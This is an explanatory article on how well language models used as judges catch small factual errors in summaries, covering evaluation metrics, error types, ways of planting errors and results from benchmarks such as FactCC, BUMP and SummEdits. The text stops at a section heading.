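# Do language models used as judges notice small factual errors in summaries?

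## What it means for a language model to judge a summary's accuracy

Language models summarize news reports, scientific papers, meetings and medical consultations, and some of those summaries contain mistakes. Checking a summary by hand requires reading the original document, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Many researchers therefore use a second language model to check it. They give the model the original document (the source) and the summary, and ask in plain language whether the summary is accurate. A general model that does this from instructions alone, without training for the task, is called a prompt-based judge. The wider practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge".

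Some mistakes are gross, such as a summary about the wrong event. Others come down to one digit, one name or one missing word. Take a newspaper report of a council meeting, and this accurate summary of it:

> The council voted on 12 May to spend £4.2 million on repairs to three schools.

A corrupted version swaps two digits:

> The council voted on 12 May to spend £2.4 million on repairs to three schools.

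A harmless rewording changes more of the text and none of the facts:

> On 12 May the council voted to spend £4.2 million on repairing three schools.

A good judge objects to the incorrect figure of £2.4 million and accepts the accurate rewording. If it objects to both, it may have reacted only to a change of wording. The accurate sentence and the version with the wrong figure form a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ by one small edit that makes one of them wrong.

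### Consistency with the source is not truth

Factual consistency means that the source supports everything in the summary. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from fact-checking. A consistency checker looks only at the source, "without guarantee that the information is true", whereas a fact-checker compares a claim with all available knowledge.

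A summary can be consistent with its source without being true, and vice versa. If the newspaper misprinted the sum and the council really approved £4.5 million, a summary that gives £4.2 million is consistent with the article but false. A summary that correctly adds that all three schools date from the 1960s is true, but it is inconsistent with the article if the article never mentioned their age.

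Real summaries also add details that are missing from the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. An article about the London mayoral race never gave the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly added "2016". They call such an addition an extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source. For example, another summary of the same article called Sadiq Khan, one of the candidates, a former mayor. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions, though over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their data were wrong.

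The standard used to judge accuracy can change which summaries score higher. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five current models, using four automatic checkers run on GPT-5.4. One of their datasets pairs research papers with summaries for lay readers. When the checkers had access to only the paper, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models averaged 0.741. When the checkers could also search the web, the human score rose to about its level on the other datasets. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people who write for lay readers add correct background that the paper lacks.

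Tests of models that judge summaries usually concern consistency with the source, so an "error" is a claim that contradicts the source or adds to it. A judge may still rely on facts it learned in training, so some experimenters withhold the source to see how its judgments change.

### Forms of the question

A judge's prompt needs little more than the source text, the summary and a question. A minimal prompt might begin: "Here is a newspaper report, followed by a summary of it. Judge the summary only against the report." It would then end with one of these instructions.

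| Form | Closing instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Does the report support every statement in the summary? Answer yes or no. | One of two labels |
| Rating | Rate the summary from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the report supports every statement. | A number |
| Choice | Which summary, A or B, does the report support better? | A preference |
| Error list | Quote each statement in the summary that the report does not support. | A list, perhaps empty |

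Published prompts look much like this. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT with a yes-or-no question, a choice between A and B, and a rating from 1 to 10. In the same month, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a scale from 0 to 100 and another of one to five stars, each with and without a human-written reference summary for comparison. Scales from 1 to 5 remain common. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) includes one among its summary prompts, and Liu and colleagues showed each judge the source with six summaries at once and asked for a ranking and scores from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

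The form of the question matters for small errors. A yes-or-no question with a strict definition leaves no room for "mostly right"; Luo and colleagues counted answers such as "partially consistent" as a no. A rating allows leniency and can also reflect qualities that the model wasn't asked to judge. In one of their cases, three experts had marked a short summary as fully consistent, but ChatGPT gave it 1 out of 10 because it left out other facts from the article. The same problem occurs when a model chooses between two summaries. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini tended to reject both summaries as uninformative until the researchers told it to pick the more faithful one in such cases.

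A choice between two versions also helps the judge considerably, because it can compare the wrong text with the correct one. In an example from Luo and colleagues, an article reported that people on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income, and the summary dropped the words "half of". When asked for a yes or no, ChatGPT accepted the summary. When given the same sentence beside a correct one, it chose the correct one and explained what was missing from the other. Over 373 such pairs it chose correctly 85.2% of the time, slightly above the 83.9% reported for people. Someone checking a single new summary has no correct version to compare it with, so this result is weak evidence of how well the judge would do in ordinary use.

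Claim-splitting pipelines break a summary into single claims, check each one and combine the results. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports on a competition whose organisers had the model Gemma 4 31B check notes in this way. For the entry with the lowest rate, Gemma marked 0.08% of claims as hallucinated. The rate could be that low because the notes were very accurate, because Gemma missed errors, or both.

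### Measuring a judge

Suppose an experimenter gives a judge 100 accurate summaries and 100 that each contain one planted error. The judge flags 60 of the corrupted summaries and 10 of the accurate ones.

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of summaries with an error that the judge flags or marks down | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | Share of accurate summaries that the judge wrongly flags | 10/100 = 0.10 |
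| Specificity | One minus the false-alarm rate | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75 |

Researchers use balanced accuracy because plain accuracy can make a poor judge look good when errors are rare. In the version of SummEval (a standard collection of news summaries with human ratings) that Luo and colleagues used for yes-or-no verdicts, 90.6% of the summaries are consistent, so a judge that passes every summary is right 90.6% of the time. But it catches none of the inconsistent summaries (a sensitivity of 0) and passes all the consistent ones (a specificity of 1). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.5, the same as coin-tossing.

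A score near 0.75 is realistic. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) reports 0.774 for GPT-4o and 0.749 for Qwen3-Next-80B when they check summaries of conversations. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on six older datasets and took the majority verdict; Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.81. However, the score doesn't distinguish a judge that misses many errors from one that raises many false alarms. Given 100 corrupted and 100 accurate summaries, a judge that flags 50 of the corrupted ones and none of the accurate ones scores 0.75, and so does a judge that flags 95 of the corrupted ones and 45 of the accurate ones. To know how often a judge misses errors, readers need its sensitivity, reported together with its false-alarm rate.

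Comparing a judge's ratings with human ratings requires other statistics. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a straight line. For each summary, the judge's mean rating is subtracted from the judge's rating, the human mean is subtracted from the human rating, and the two differences are multiplied. The correlation is the average of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the ratings. It is the number of pairs of summaries that the judge and human order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four summaries make six pairs, so a judge that agrees on five and disagrees on one has a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Variants of the formula treat ties differently.

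### What came before prompted judges

The oldest automatic metrics, such as ROUGE, count words. ROUGE, long the standard for summaries, measures how many words and short word sequences a summary shares with a reference, so a wrong digit barely changes the score. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses its meaning but leaves almost every word and word pair unchanged. Their metric, QAGS, generates questions from the summary (such as "How much will the council spend?"), answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers. On one news dataset, its Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.55, against 0.18 for the two-word version of ROUGE. Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another.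 *SummaC* (2021) applied such a model to summaries and reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across six datasets, the best result at the time. Other metrics are trained directly on the task. Kryściński and colleagues swapped names, numbers and pronouns in sentences from news articles and trained their metric, FactCC, to detect the changes. In 2023, Luo and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which had no such training, to reason step by step, and it beat all of these metrics on three of the six datasets.

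### Why agreement with people is not enough

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, note that researchers have validated most of these metrics against human labels. The usual evidence for prompted judges is also a correlation with human ratings, but a judge can correlate highly with those ratings and still miss small errors. Suppose people rate ten summaries, two at each mark from 1 to 5. The two rated 4 each contain one wrong figure and no other fault, and the two rated 5 have no faults. A judge gives every summary the same mark as people did, except that it gives the two with a wrong figure a 5. Its Pearson correlation with the human ratings is 0.97, although it missed both small errors. The correlation is high because the judge matches people on the large differences between summaries that are badly wrong and summaries that are nearly right.

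Luo and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with human scores on the FRANK dataset, compared with 0.20 for the best earlier metric they tested. But when they asked ChatGPT to judge whether each summary was consistent, it passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries on five of six datasets and did poorly at finding the inconsistent ones. FRANK also combines summaries from two news collections, and the correlations within them were only 0.50 and 0.34, so part of the overall figure probably reflects a difference between the collections. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) reports a case in which the correlation could not be calculated because GPT-4 had given full marks for consistency to every summary from one system.

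These are old models, and agreement has risen. Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that their rankings of summaries for faithfulness agreed with people's at a Kendall's tau of 0.66 to 0.74. *DocScope* (2026) tested newer models on yes-or-no judgements of factual consistency in answers about long documents. It reported a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 0.79 for GPT-5.5. A judge that scores this well can't be missing most errors of every size, but it could still miss nearly all the small ones. If half the items contain one error each, and a tenth of those errors are small, a judge that catches every large error but no small ones, and raises no false alarms, has a kappa of 0.90.

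Outside summarisation, too, models can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the faulty ones. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked pairs of sentences from grammar tests, in which one sentence is supposed to be better than the other. They agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of pairs, more than a panel of five people did. But a panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs as faulty when 5.5% were, so it caught less than a third of the faulty pairs even if every flag was right.

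Some evidence also suggests that judges and people struggle with different cases, especially when rating consistency. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open models rate the SummEval summaries. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion being rated, and called a case hard when the ratings strayed unusually far from the prediction. For consistency, 74.7% of cases were hard for the models and 50.8% for people. When they kept only the expert raters and the seven largest judges, the two groups agreed fairly well on which summaries were good (a rank correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all on which were hard to rate (0.09). The study measured unusual ratings rather than missed errors, and its largest judge had only 14 billion parameters, so the result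 is suggestive at best for frontier models.

Human labels also have a weakness, because people overlook small errors and disagree about them. The annotators whom Wang and colleagues hired to test QAGS reached a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.51 on one dataset and 0.34 on the other. A judge that misses the same wrong figure as the annotators gets credit for agreeing with them. An experimenter who plants an error doesn't need annotators to identify it. If the report gives £4.2 million and the experimenter changes the summary's figure to £2.4 million, the experimenter already knows the summary is wrong and only has to check whether the judge objects.

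## How summaries with known errors are made

Making one minimal pair by hand takes a minute, but a test needs hundreds. Each corrupted summary should read naturally and contain a real error of a kind that summarisers make. Many doubts about a judge's measured sensitivity arise from how the pairs were made.

### Choosing accurate summaries

The original summary has to be accurate. If the council summary already gave the wrong date, a judge might flag the £2.4 million version because of the date, and correctly flagging the original would count as a false alarm.

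The safest text to add errors to is a sentence copied from the source, which Kryściński and colleagues used to train FactCC. It's certainly consistent with the source, but a judge can check it by matching words. Human-written reference summaries are more realistic but less reliable. XSum, a popular collection of BBC articles, uses each article's first sentence as its summary, and that sentence often contains details missing from the rest. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) cites an estimate that 75% of these summaries contain unsupported or wrong material. For this reason, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) avoided XSum in *BUMP*. They used CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries run to a few sentences, though they acknowledge that some of those are unfaithful too.

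Experimenters can also start from model-written summaries that people have checked. Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, used these, reference summaries and sentences copied from the source for their test collection, AdvFact. In the reference summaries, 78% of the three-word sequences did not occur in the source, compared with none in the copied sentences.

To show the later steps, the council summary needs a second sentence:

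> The council voted on 12 May to spend £4.2 million on repairs to three schools. Head teachers had asked for the money after a storm damaged the roofs.

Suppose that the newspaper report supports all of this, and also mentions £2.4 million for a new library.

### Choosing the types of error

The most widely used list of error types is in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). Three of its seven types are errors within a single statement, about what happened, who or what took part, or when, where or how it happened. Two are errors in the links between statements, and two cover statements that can't be checked against the source.

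| Type | What is wrong | Council example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The council **refused** on 12 May to spend £4.2 million on repairs to three schools. |
| Entity | A participant or one of its attributes, such as an amount | The council voted on 12 May to spend **£2.4 million** on repairs to three schools. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or similar | The council voted on **21 May** to spend £4.2 million on repairs to three schools. |
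| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | **It** had asked for the money after a storm damaged the roofs. ("It" now means the council.) |
| Discourse link | The order or cause that connects statements | Head teachers had asked for the money **before** a storm damaged the roofs. |
| Out-of-article | The source doesn't contain the information | The council **also promised two new playgrounds**. |
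| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | The council voted three **spend on repairs** £4.2 million to schools. |

Pagnoni and colleagues had three people label each sentence of 2,250 summaries by the summarisation models of the time. The most common errors were entity and coreference errors in CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article and entity errors in XSum. Only about 1% of errors fitted none of the seven types. Annotators agreed more on whether a sentence was wrong (a kappa of 0.58) than on the type of error (0.39, counting only sentences that all three had called wrong). Some of that disagreement carries over into results broken down by error type.

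Researchers have adapted the list. *FRSUM* (2022) merges coreference, link and grammar errors into one category because these errors are rare in generated summaries. Ma and colleagues dropped link, grammar and out-of-article errors as separate types, and split predicate, entity and circumstance errors into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, as Maynez and colleagues had done with hallucinations. With coreference errors, their list also has seven types. In the council example, £2.4 million is an intrinsic error because the report gives that figure for the library. A figure of £3.7 million would be an extrinsic error because it appears nowhere in the report.

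### Making the edit

A rule-based program can add errors without human help. FactCC's program replaces a name or number in a sentence with another from the source. It also swaps pronouns and negates verbs. Kryściński and colleagues produced just over a million training examples this way, about half of them inconsistent with their sources.

The rules for inserting errors are crude. FactCC puts dates and amounts in one group, so it could change £4.2 million to £2.4 million, but it could equally replace a date with an amount and produce "The council voted on £2.4 million to spend £4.2 million". Its negation rule adds "not" after an auxiliary verb, so it can change "Head teachers had asked for the money" to "Head teachers had not asked for the money", but it can't negate "The council voted", which has no auxiliary.

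*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) used similar rules and added one that replaces adjectives with their opposites. Chen and colleagues designed their rules by studying 140 of FactCC's mistakes. They replaced verbs and adjectives with antonyms, edited numbers, replaced names, and deleted clauses or prepositional phrases. They applied these four operations to six base collections to create the 24 diagnostic sets of AdvFact.

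Ma and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.50 per edit to put exactly one error into a reference summary while changing as little as possible. For 100 articles, they asked for each of the seven error types, which gave 693 usable pairs. For another 100 articles, other workers could make any error they liked, which gave 196 more. People can make edits that no simple rule would produce. For example, one article described an elevator shaft used by several businesses in a building, and the summary called it "communal". A worker who could choose any error changed this to "private", which a reader can recognize as wrong only by inferring that a shaft shared by several businesses isn't private.

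People also misunderstand instructions. The researchers had to relabel 16% of the requested edits. Some workers treated an amount of money as a circumstance, although the scheme counts it as part of an entity, and some were supposed to introduce a new word but used one that was already in the article.

**Language models.** An early method deletes a phrase and has a model fill the gap. In an example from *CLIFF* (2021), an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" became an owl found dead in London. The same method might change the first sentence of the council summary to "The council voted on 12 May to spend £4.2 million on a new sports centre". The result is usually fluent, because the model picks words that fit the sentence, but it may not be wrong. The model could also fill the gap with "repairs to local schools", which would not be an error. Goyal and Durrett describe another method, which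 takes a paraphrasing model's tenth-best attempt on the assumption that it is more likely than the best one to contain a mistake.

Current models can follow an instruction to plant an error. *SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) extended an earlier collection, SummEdits, by having models name one phrase and its replacement instead of rewriting the summary. Edits made by models can look as good as those made by experts. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026), evaluators compared the two kinds of edit blind, on answers to questions at five levels of accuracy, and 85% of the comparisons were ties.

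### Controlling the number of errors

Putting only one error in each summary lets an experimenter know what the judge missed. If a summary contains several errors, the judge can give the right verdict after noticing just one of them. For example, a judge that has a 40% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, will flag 40% of summaries with one error but 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of summaries with three. Sensitivity figures are therefore not comparable between tests that use different numbers of errors per summary.

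Researchers can plant increasing numbers of errors to test whether a score keeps falling as a summary gets worse. Gabriel and colleagues planted up to one, two or three errors in 500 summaries from each of three collections: XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum (a set of written chat conversations).

A program set to insert up to a given number of errors may insert fewer. For example, a rule that swaps pronouns does nothing to a sentence without pronouns, and XSum summaries are one sentence long. When set to insert up to one entity error, the program changed only 59% of the XSum summaries. When set to insert up to three, it changed 86%, with an average of 1.6 errors per summary across the whole set. If an experimenter counted every summary in the one-error set as wrong, a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.59. The program has to discard the summaries it failed to change, or at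 least report how many there were.

### Checking the edits and adding harmless ones

Someone then has to read a sample of the edits and ask whether each one made the summary wrong and whether the sentence still reads like English. Chen and colleagues checked 50 examples of each operation:

| Operation | Correct label | Correct grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 90% | 84% |
| Numbers | 98% | 90% |
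| Names | 96% | 92% |
| Deleted clauses and phrases | 90% | 82% |

They took these results as evidence that the sets were reliable. The sets probably were reliable enough for comparing weak metrics, but a 10% error rate in the labels is large when measuring a good judge. If a tenth of the planted errors change no fact, a perfect judge will accept them and appear to have a sensitivity of 0.90. An experimenter who measures 0.88 then can't tell whether the judge missed 12% of the real errors or hardly any.

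A rule that swaps one expression for another introduces no error when both mean the same thing, as "the council" and "the local authority" might in a report. People make such edits too. In one BUMP pair, the original summary says that flash floods hit St Louis, and the edited version reads "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods". Ma and colleagues count this as a predicate error, but the article describes floods in the city and says that storms "pummeled" the central United States, so a careful reader could object to the grammar and accept the fact.

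Harmless edits, such as the earlier rewording of the council summary, are the control. FactCC's training data include paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back. AdvFact includes accurate edits that look suspicious, such as replacing "in 2019" with "two years before 2021", or shortening a full name to a first name. AdvFact also treats deleting a clause as harmless. It usually is, but if the council had voted to spend the money on condition that the government paid half, deleting the condition would create an error. Labeling such edits harmless inflates the measured false-alarm rate. If a tenth of the "harmless" edits change a fact, even a perfect judge will have a measured false-alarm rate of 10%.

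Language models now write many of the harmless edits. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify and reword summaries. They acknowledged that the model may have introduced errors, but believed this was rare.

The control works best if the harmless edits are as large and clumsy as the harmful ones. Otherwise a judge can score well by objecting to awkward sentences. FactCC's training examples, both accurate and inaccurate, have words repeated or dropped at random, mainly to prepare the metric for badly generated text. This also means that a repeated word doesn't reveal whether an example is accurate.

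### What the first benchmarks found

These collections were made before prompted judges became common. Researchers used them to test word-counting, question-answering and trained metrics, so the scores don't directly measure how well current models notice errors. The results still help us understand what this kind of test measures.

FactCC showed in 2019 that a model trained on planted errors could detect some real ones. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 summary sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand. The same base model reached about 52% when trained on either of two large collections of human-written claims, one for entailment and one for fact-checking.

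*GO FIGURE* set out five conditions that a valid metric should meet:

- **Boundedness:** its scores lie between that of an unrelated summary and that of an accurate one.
- **Sensitivity:** its scores fall as errors increase.
- **Robustness:** this holds for different types of error.
- **Generality:** it holds for different kinds of text.
- **Human correlation:** its scores agree with people's judgements.

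Gabriel and colleagues tested ten metrics, and two common forms of ROUGE failed badly. ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, gave uncorrupted XSum summaries an average of 9.32. The average rose to 9.42, 9.49 and 9.55 for summaries with one, two and three planted errors that did not involve names or pronouns. A likely reason is that negating a verb adds words such as "did" and "not", which also occur in most sources.

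Scores on most of the other metrics fell as they should, but the statistic that Gabriel and colleagues used doesn't show how much they fell. They correlated the number of errors with the average score at each of three error levels, so any steady decline, however small, gives a correlation close to −1. As entity errors in XSum rose from one to three, FEQA, a question-answering metric, fell from 23.2 to 15.8. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, fell only from 83.5 to 83.2. Both declines gave a correlation of −1.00. An average can also decline steadily while many individual summaries keep the same score.

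The metrics did much worse on errors that real summarisers had made than on planted ones. Across 250 generated XSum summaries, BERTScore's correlation with the level of error was −0.17, the best of the ten metrics, and FEQA's was 0.04.

Accuracy scores on AdvFact's sets can't be compared directly because the sets contain different mixtures of accurate and inaccurate text. FactCC scored 86% on the 503 sentences mentioned above, but 441 of them were accurate, so accepting every sentence would have scored 88%. The versions with antonyms are all inaccurate, so FactCC's 13% score on them is more informative because it measures how often it detected errors made with antonyms. FactCC's training had included swapped names but no antonyms, and it scored 87% on the set with replaced names, which mixes accurate and inaccurate edits.

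A second comparison shows why the controls are necessary: without them, FactCC would seem to do far better here than the earlier 13%. It flagged 63% of human-written reference summaries into which Chen and colleagues had put antonyms, but it also flagged 59% of the same kind of summaries before they were edited. It was responding to the free wording of human summaries and hardly to the antonyms, and its balanced accuracy was 0.52.

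Chen and colleagues then added 34,912 of their own edits to a version of FactCC's training data. Sensitivity to antonyms in the 503-sentence collection rose from 9% to 80%. Accuracy on that collection's unedited sentences stayed about the same (88.3% before, 88.1% after), but it rose by one to five points in four of the other five collections. A metric can learn to detect a particular kind of edit without getting much better at finding the errors in real summaries.

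BUMP compared two ways of scoring a metric. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the corrupted summary a lower score than the original. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accurate summary scores higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one, which is usually about a different article. Guessing would give an ROC AUC of 50%. The table gives results for five of the 12 metrics on the 693 summaries edited to contain an assigned type of error.

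| Metric | Basis of the score | Consistency | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | How probable a summarisation model finds the summary, given the source | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| CoCo | How much that probability depends on the relevant parts of the source | 90.8% | 56.4% |
| QAFactEval | Questions answered from both texts | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| Q² | Questions answered from both texts | 65.7% | 64.2% |
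| FactCC | Training on rule-made errors | 59.5% | 57.2% |

BARTScore came first on consistency and fifth on ROC AUC, while Q² came second from last on consistency and second on ROC AUC. Both measures are correct, but they can rank metrics differently. Suppose a metric gives one summary 0.9 and its corrupted version 0.8, and gives another summary 0.5 and its corrupted version 0.4. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its consistency is 100%. But the second accurate summary scores lower than the first corrupted one, so no single cut-off separates the accurate summaries from the corrupted ones. Only three of the four possible comparisons between an accurate summary and a corrupted one come out right, which gives an ROC AUC of 75%.

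For someone checking a new summary without a corrected version to compare it with, ROC AUC is the relevant figure, and a consistency of 92% matters very little. Tests of prompted judges that report only whether a rating fell after an edit have the same limitation.

### Edits that are too easy

Some planted errors are so obvious that finding them is little evidence that a model can check facts. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) tested whether language models assign a higher probability to a correct XSum summary than to a version with a FactCC-style swap. All 14 models did so in at least 85% of cases for every type of swap. GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, did so for 98% of negations, although it is too weak to be trusted to check a summary. It probably preferred many of the originals because they read better.

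Rule-made edits are often obvious in this way. One of FactCC's published examples refers to "Charlton coach Bordeaux", with a city in place of a man's name. One from *GO FIGURE* describes an exhibition at "the new york headquarters in the un", and one from AdvFact describes children decorating eggs on the lawn of the "black house". A judge could reject all three without reading the source. In the council example, £4.2 billion for three schools would also look suspicious, but £2.4 million is plausible. An experimenter can test for this problem by giving the judge the summaries alone. If it still picks out the corrupted ones, the edits contain clues that don't depend on the source.

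Other edits can be detected only with the source, but with hardly any reading of it. A program that only checks whether each number in the summary also occurs in the report will catch £3.7 million but miss £2.4 million, because the report gives that figure for the library. BUMP's results fit this pattern. When the type of error was specified in advance, BLEU, an old metric that counts shared word sequences, scored the corrupted version lower in 76% of pairs with extrinsic errors but only 52% of those with intrinsic errors. For BARTScore, the figures were 93% and 92%. A test made mostly of extrinsic swaps therefore makes crude methods look better than they are.

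Thorat and colleagues removed date, number and antonym swaps from their collection because these errors can be trivial for newer models to detect. Removing them makes a test harder, but the test then doesn't measure how often a judge misses such errors. A wrong sum of money, even if it is easy to detect, may be the error that matters most to the reader of a council report.

### Planted errors and real ones

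A judge's sensitivity to planted errors predicts how well it will work on real summaries only if summarisers make similar errors. Goyal and Durrett compared planted errors with those summarisers make and found large differences. In XSum summaries generated by BART, a leading model at the time, 60% of the errors were extrinsic, meaning they added information that was not in the article. In CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of generated summaries contained errors, and most of those errors came from shortening or merging sentences. Rule-based edits produced few errors of that kind, apart from swapped pronouns.

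Kryściński and colleagues give an example of a merging error. An article reported that police had arrested Nyia Parler, 41, whose quadriplegic son had been left in the woods. A summariser wrote "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods for days". Every detail comes from the article, but the sentence gives the son his mother's name and age. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of the errors FactCC missed were failures of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to turn into rules.

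Metrics trained on planted errors can do much worse on real summaries. Several that Goyal and Durrett trained this way scored over 90% on new planted errors, around 75% on real CNN/DailyMail summaries, and 51 to 54% on real XSum summaries, where guessing gives 50%. Pagnoni and colleagues found that entailment-based metrics did better on CNN/DailyMail summaries by older systems than on those by newer pretrained models, and inferred that rule-made errors resemble the older systems' mistakes.

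A prompted judge has no such training to overfit, so these falls in accuracy don't apply to it directly. The mixture of errors still affects its score. Suppose a judge catches 90% of swapped numbers and names but 40% of wrongly merged facts. If 80% of the errors in a test are swaps and the rest are wrong merges, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.80. If only 20% of the errors in real summaries are swaps, its sensitivity falls to 0.50. Reporting each error type separately lets readers repeat this calculation for their own mixture.

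*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) combined nine collections of labelled summaries and found that the distribution of error types shifted over time and differed even between collections of summaries from the same summarisers. A mixture of edits modelled on the errors summarisers made in 2021 may therefore poorly represent those of a 2026 model.

Errors written by people aren't necessarily more realistic. Ma and colleagues found that most metrics had an ROC AUC of 50 to 70% on BUMP, against 70 to 84% on a comparable set of generated summaries, and concluded that human-written errors are harder to detect. This may be partly because BUMP uses minimal pairs, in which the accurate and inaccurate summaries differ by only a word or two, whereas a generated summary with one error may have others or be badly written throughout. Ma and colleagues also found that a summarisation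 model assigned lower probability to the edited summaries than to its own output. That's weak evidence that the errors themselves are unusual, because a model generates text to which it assigns high probability, and the unedited human summaries might well have scored low too.

Another approach starts from errors that models really made. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries by language models in which annotators had found a mistake and corrected it with as small an edit as possible. Each summary and its correction form a minimal pair. This approach shares a weakness with human labels, because a wrong figure that the annotators overlook never enters the test.

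## Tests that ask whether an edited summary matches its source

The most direct way to test a prompted judge is to give it a source and an edited summary and ask whether the source supports the summary, which is nearly the same task it faces in ordinary use. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 17 language models using FactCC's rule-based swaps. They then tested the better models on SummEdits, a harder collection of their own.

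### Simple swaps

Rule-based edits sometimes go wrong, so Laban and colleagues picked 150 FactCC examples by hand. Twenty-five were accurate, and the rest included 25 examples each of swapped dates, swapped names, swapped numbers, swapped pronouns and negated verbs.

With short zero-shot prompts, GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 91.3% and ChatGPT 84.3%, while small open models such as LLaMA-13B scored about 50%. Two older metrics scored higher than GPT-4, SummaC at 96.8% and QAFactEval at 93.6%. On SummEdits they scored only 58.8% and 65.7%, so they were probably good at detecting crude swaps but not at checking facts in general.

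GPT-4's score fell with more elaborate prompts, to 85.7% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning and to 66.3% when they cast it as a journalist checking a text before publication. The test has only 25 accurate sentences, so each false alarm lowers balanced accuracy by two points, and small differences mean little.

The next table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the models, averaged over all the prompts.

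| Sentence | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Claude 1.3 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 86.1 | 87.2 | 71.7 | 96.5 |
| Swapped number | 84.3 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 52.0 |
| Negated verb | 81.6 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 65.1 |
| Swapped name | 77.3 | 63.5 | 80.3 | 45.3 |
| Swapped date | 74.9 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 47.7 |
| Swapped pronoun | 74.1 | 66.7 | 78.1 | 38.9 |

Claude 1.3 caught the most errors of the four models but also rejected 28% of the accurate sentences. PaLM 2 accepted nearly all the accurate sentences and about half of the wrong ones. Pronoun swaps, which may change only one or two letters, were the hardest type of error for the 17 models on average.

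A judge can also reject a wrong sentence for a bad reason. Two annotators read more than 3,600 of the models' explanations for calling a corrupted sentence inconsistent. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard explained the error correctly, without adding anything wrong, more than half the time. Nine of the 16 models in this part of the study did so in fewer than 10% of cases. In one example, the edited sentence referred to the television judge Mary Berry as "he". GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 both pointed out the pronoun, but Claude 1.3 also objected to the statement that Berry had cited loyalty to the BBC, which the article supports.

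Laban and colleagues also asked the models to look for one type of error and ignore the others, using only the 125 corrupted sentences. A judge that always answered yes would find every error of the requested type, and 20% of its positive answers would be right. GPT-4 did little better with zero-shot prompts. It found 88 to 100% of the errors of each requested type, and 20 to 31% of its positive answers were right. It detected errors but mostly failed to limit its answers to the requested type. Testing which kinds of error a judge misses therefore requires planting each kind separately, because naming one kind in the prompt won't isolate it.

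### How SummEdits works

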